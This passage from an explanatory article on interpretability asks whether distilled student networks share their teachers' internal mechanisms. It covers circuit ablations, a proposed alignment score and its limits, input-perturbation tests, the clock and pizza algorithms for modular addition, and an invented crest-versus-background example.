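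The student also has no counterpart to a teacher head in layer 1. Earlier work named this head for its attention to repeated items, but the probes suggest that it mainly encodes the previous numeral. Ablating the head reduces the teacher's logit difference by more than a quarter, so it contributes to the teacher's answer.

The successor heads also differ. Haskins and Adams converted each head's output into scores for the vocabulary and checked the five highest-scoring tokens. These included the correct next numeral in 87% of examples for the teacher and 97% for the student. They included the numeral just given in 59% of examples for the teacher but under 4% for the student. The teacher's head thus promotes both the old numeral and the new one, and a later part of the network must favour the new one, whereas the student's head does more of this selection itself.

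The student is worse at the task, so this isn't a case of equal performance by different means. The teacher's logit difference of 6.11 makes the right numeral about 450 times as likely as the wrong one, while the student's difference of 3.75 makes it about 43 times as likely. On two other tasks, the student preferred the wrong token on average. Some of the differences between the circuits may therefore explain only why the student does worse.

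A larger teacher-student pair comes closer to equal performance. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, which its developers made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then distilling, had a slightly higher logit difference than its teacher on the numerals. Ablating one component lowered performance by an average of 2.2% in the student and 0.84% in the teacher. But the student has half as many components, so spreading the same total loss over them would by itself double the teacher's average. The remaining difference in reliance on single components is modest. Haskins and Adams did not trace the full circuits of this pair.

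The contrast between BERT and DistilBERT was sharper. The activations of their final MLPs had a cosine similarity of 0.93, yet ablating the MLP lowered the teacher's score by 77% and the student's by only 5%. No probe could have revealed this difference in causal importance. However, both models were poor at this task, with logit differences of 1.17 and 0.49.

The study also lacks two useful comparisons. A six-layer model trained without a teacher would show whether the student depends on single heads because of distillation or because it has fewer layers. A second GPT2 trained from a different random seed would show how much two models' circuits differ when neither was distilled from the other.

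### What the alignment score measures

Tracing circuits by hand takes a lot of work, so Haskins and Adams propose a score that a program can compute. It gives every component an influence $I$ between 0 and 1, which is the loss caused by ablating it divided by the largest such loss in the same model. It then matches each teacher component $c_T$ to the most similar student component of the same type, $c_S$, and averages over the set $M$ of matched pairs:

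$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,\,c_S) \in M} S(c_T, c_S)\,\bigl(1 - |I_T(c_T) - I_S(c_S)|\bigr)$$

Here $S$ is the similarity of the two components' activations. The score on the numeral task was 0.978 for the Llama pair, 0.945 for the GPT2 pair and 0.887 for the BERT pair.

The scale makes a score of 0.945 look closer to identity than it is. GPT2 and DistilBERT are not teacher and student, and they process text in different ways, yet they still scored 0.765. Most components have almost no influence on a narrow task, so they agree with their matches automatically. If 90 pairs in 100 were identical and irrelevant to the task, and the other 10 performed the whole task and disagreed completely, the score would be 0.9.

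The score also depends on the method. With 100 examples, the GPT2 pair scored from 0.812 to 0.948 across nine ways of normalising influence and matching components. The order of the three model pairs never changed, so the score may help a developer choose among several students of one teacher, but it can't show that a particular student shares its teacher's mechanism. On sequences of number words, for example, the GPT2 pair scored 0.940 even though DistilGPT2 ranked the wrong answer above the right one and GPT2 did the opposite.

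### Changing the inputs instead of the activations

*What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) defines a mechanism as the set of underlying properties of the input on which a network's output depends. This definition does not refer to the network's internals. For example, a classifier relies on shape rather than background if its answer changes when the object's shape changes but not when the background does. Two models share mechanisms if their answers are unaffected by the same changes.

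To test this, they built images with three redundant cues. Each image joined a CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing with the same class number, and the class also determined where a box of random pixels covered the photograph. They made seven versions of the dataset, one for each combination of cues, and trained teachers and students on all 49 pairings of versions. All the networks were ResNet-18s, so the students had the same capacity as their teachers. Test images with only some of the cues then showed which cues each student used.

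When the box was present in both the teacher's and the student's training data, the student learned to use it with almost 100% accuracy and largely ignored the photograph and the clothing. The teachers also favoured the box, so in this case the student shared its teacher's mechanism.

In other pairings, students acquired a mechanism that their teachers lacked. A teacher that detects only the box can correctly label images that contain both the box and the clothing. A student trained on those labels can learn to detect the clothing, and will then classify images that show the clothing without the box, which the teacher can't do. The two networks may agree on every image used in distillation, so agreement on those images is no evidence that they share a mechanism.

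In a second experiment, which used strings of bits, the teacher had learned a hard rule in which some bits indicate which others determine the answer. Wu and colleagues added an easy shortcut to a varying share of the student's examples. The student took longer to learn the hard rule as that share rose, and never learned it when every example contained the shortcut. The data used for distillation can therefore determine which mechanism the student learns, regardless of which mechanism the teacher uses.

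Wu and colleagues also tried losses that compare more than the teacher's and student's outputs. A contrastive loss, which rewards shared information between the two networks' last activations before the output, gave the lowest KL divergence from the teacher on test data but lowered accuracy by around 40%. Matching how the outputs respond to small changes in the input had subtler effects on the images and sped up learning of the hard rule. They caution that none of these results should be considered general.

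If the two networks behave very differently, and systematically so, when their inputs are altered, they must compute their answers differently in some way. But two networks can respond identically to every change and still reach their answers by different internal steps, so networks that share a mechanism in this behavioural sense may have different mechanisms in the causal sense.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, also worked from inputs and outputs, by masking words in prompts. They break the model's score for the correct text into the effects of combinations of words. For two words, such as "green" and "hand" in the phrase "green hand" (a beginner), the joint effect is

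$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{green only}) - v(\text{hand only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

where $v$ is the score with only those words visible. Scores of 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would give a joint effect of 1.6, which neither word has alone.

For each prompt, they compared the 10% of word combinations with the largest effects in the teacher with the same top 10% in the student. The two sets overlapped by 20 to 22% before distillation and by 21 to 32% after it, depending on the method and the model. Random sets would overlap by 10%. Distilled students therefore seem to share only a minority of their teachers' most important word combinations. It is hard to say how low this overlap is without knowing the overlap between two separately trained copies of the teacher, because a ranking of thousands of small effects may be unstable even between very similar models.

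### Two ways to add on a clock face

Networks that perform equally well using different computations are easiest to study on a task with an exact answer. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. Their networks represent each number $a$ as a point on a circle, $E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ sets the spacing between numbers. A network usually uses several circles with different spacings.

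The clock algorithm adds the two angles. It does so by multiplying coordinates, since

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

and a similar formula gives the sine. The logit for a candidate answer $c$ is then $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which needs no multiplication of the inputs:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

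The average lies inside the circle, along a line whose angle is half that of the sum. The network then doubles this angle using absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. The logit becomes $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$.

On an ordinary clock, 10 and 3 lie at 300 and 90 degrees. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their average lies at 15 degrees, 0.26 of the radius from the centre, and doubling 15 degrees gives 30 again. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their average is at the centre and has no direction. The pizza algorithm fails on such pairs unless it also uses a circle with a different spacing, where the two numbers are not opposite.

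That weakness helps tell the algorithms apart. The correct answer's logit depended strongly on the difference between the inputs in the network that Zhong and colleagues classed as a pizza, but not in the one they classed as a clock. When they isolated one circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits, against 75% for the clock formula. The network was then right on only 32.8% of inputs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences. The gradients with respect to the two inputs were also almost identical in the pizza network (a similarity of 0.99) but not in the clock network (0.33).

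A linear probe on the embeddings would not have detected the difference. Both networks place the numbers on circles, so a probe for a number's position on a circle should be equally accurate on both.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the contrast is not as deep as it seemed. They downloaded the two kinds of network and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention, where the algorithms should diverge. They grouped the neurons by the circle they respond to and analyzed each group as a whole. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of a group's variation, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, instead of forming the ring that the clock algorithm predicts. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close, which was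 supposed to distinguish the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly argues, at a more abstract level, that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem despite their low-level differences. The theorem gives a way to find a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it.

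The new analysis is good evidence against the claim that one network multiplies coordinates just as a clock would, but the measured differences in the gradients and logits remain. The networks may follow one broad algorithm and still differ in how they carry it out, so researchers can agree on most of the measurements and disagree about whether there are two mechanisms. None of these networks was distilled from another, but a comparison of teacher and student would face the same problem, so researchers need to choose the level of description before the experiment.

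### Evidence that would justify the claim

Probe results become persuasive when interventions and tests on unusual inputs support the same conclusion. In an invented example, a teacher and two students distinguish a crested species from a very similar uncrested one. Photos usually show the crested species in woodland and the other on open water, so a network could use either the crest or the background.

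The researcher fits the probes to photographs edited so that every combination of crest and background appears equally often, which prevents a probe from inferring the crest from the background. For patching, the researcher makes 400 pairs of images that differ only in the crest and 400 that differ only in the background. The researcher uses half of each set to find the small group of units whose replacement changes the answer most often, and the other half to compute the scores. Patches from pairs that differ only in the shade of the sky change 3% of answers in each network.

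| Measurement (%) | Teacher | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Linear probe for crest, best layer (chance is 50) | 95 | 54 | 54 |
| Non-linear probe for crest, best layer | 96 | 55 | 93 |
| Answers changed by patching the crest | 84 | 4 | 81 |
| Answers changed by patching the background | 5 | 83 | 6 |
| Accuracy with the usual backgrounds swapped | 91 | 12 | 90 |
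| Accuracy on a plain grey background | 90 | 52 | 88 |

The two students have the same accuracy and the same linear probe score, but only Student 1 has a different mechanism from the teacher, in the sense that it uses different features. Patching the crest changes Student 1's answers about as rarely as patching the sky, and the one-point difference is within the error for 200 pairs. Patching the background changes most of its answers, and it is nearly always wrong when the backgrounds are swapped. The crest isn't a backup cue either, because Student 1 did not do well with a grey background, which gives no information. Student 2 depends on the crest as much as the teacher does but encodes it in a form the linear probe can't decode.

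The results for Student 2 would not show whether it processes the crest the same way its teacher does. To claim that it performs a different computation on the same feature, a researcher would need two explicit hypotheses that predict different errors or different responses to an intervention. The clock and pizza algorithms, for example, make different predictions for numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

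To attribute Student 1's mechanism to distillation, the researcher would also need to train more networks. If two of five new teachers, trained the same way from different random seeds, also relied on the background, the difference between the original teacher and Student 1 could be ordinary variation between training runs. The claim that distillation changed the mechanism would be well supported if new teachers and label-trained networks of the student's size consistently used the crest, while only the distilled students relied on the background.
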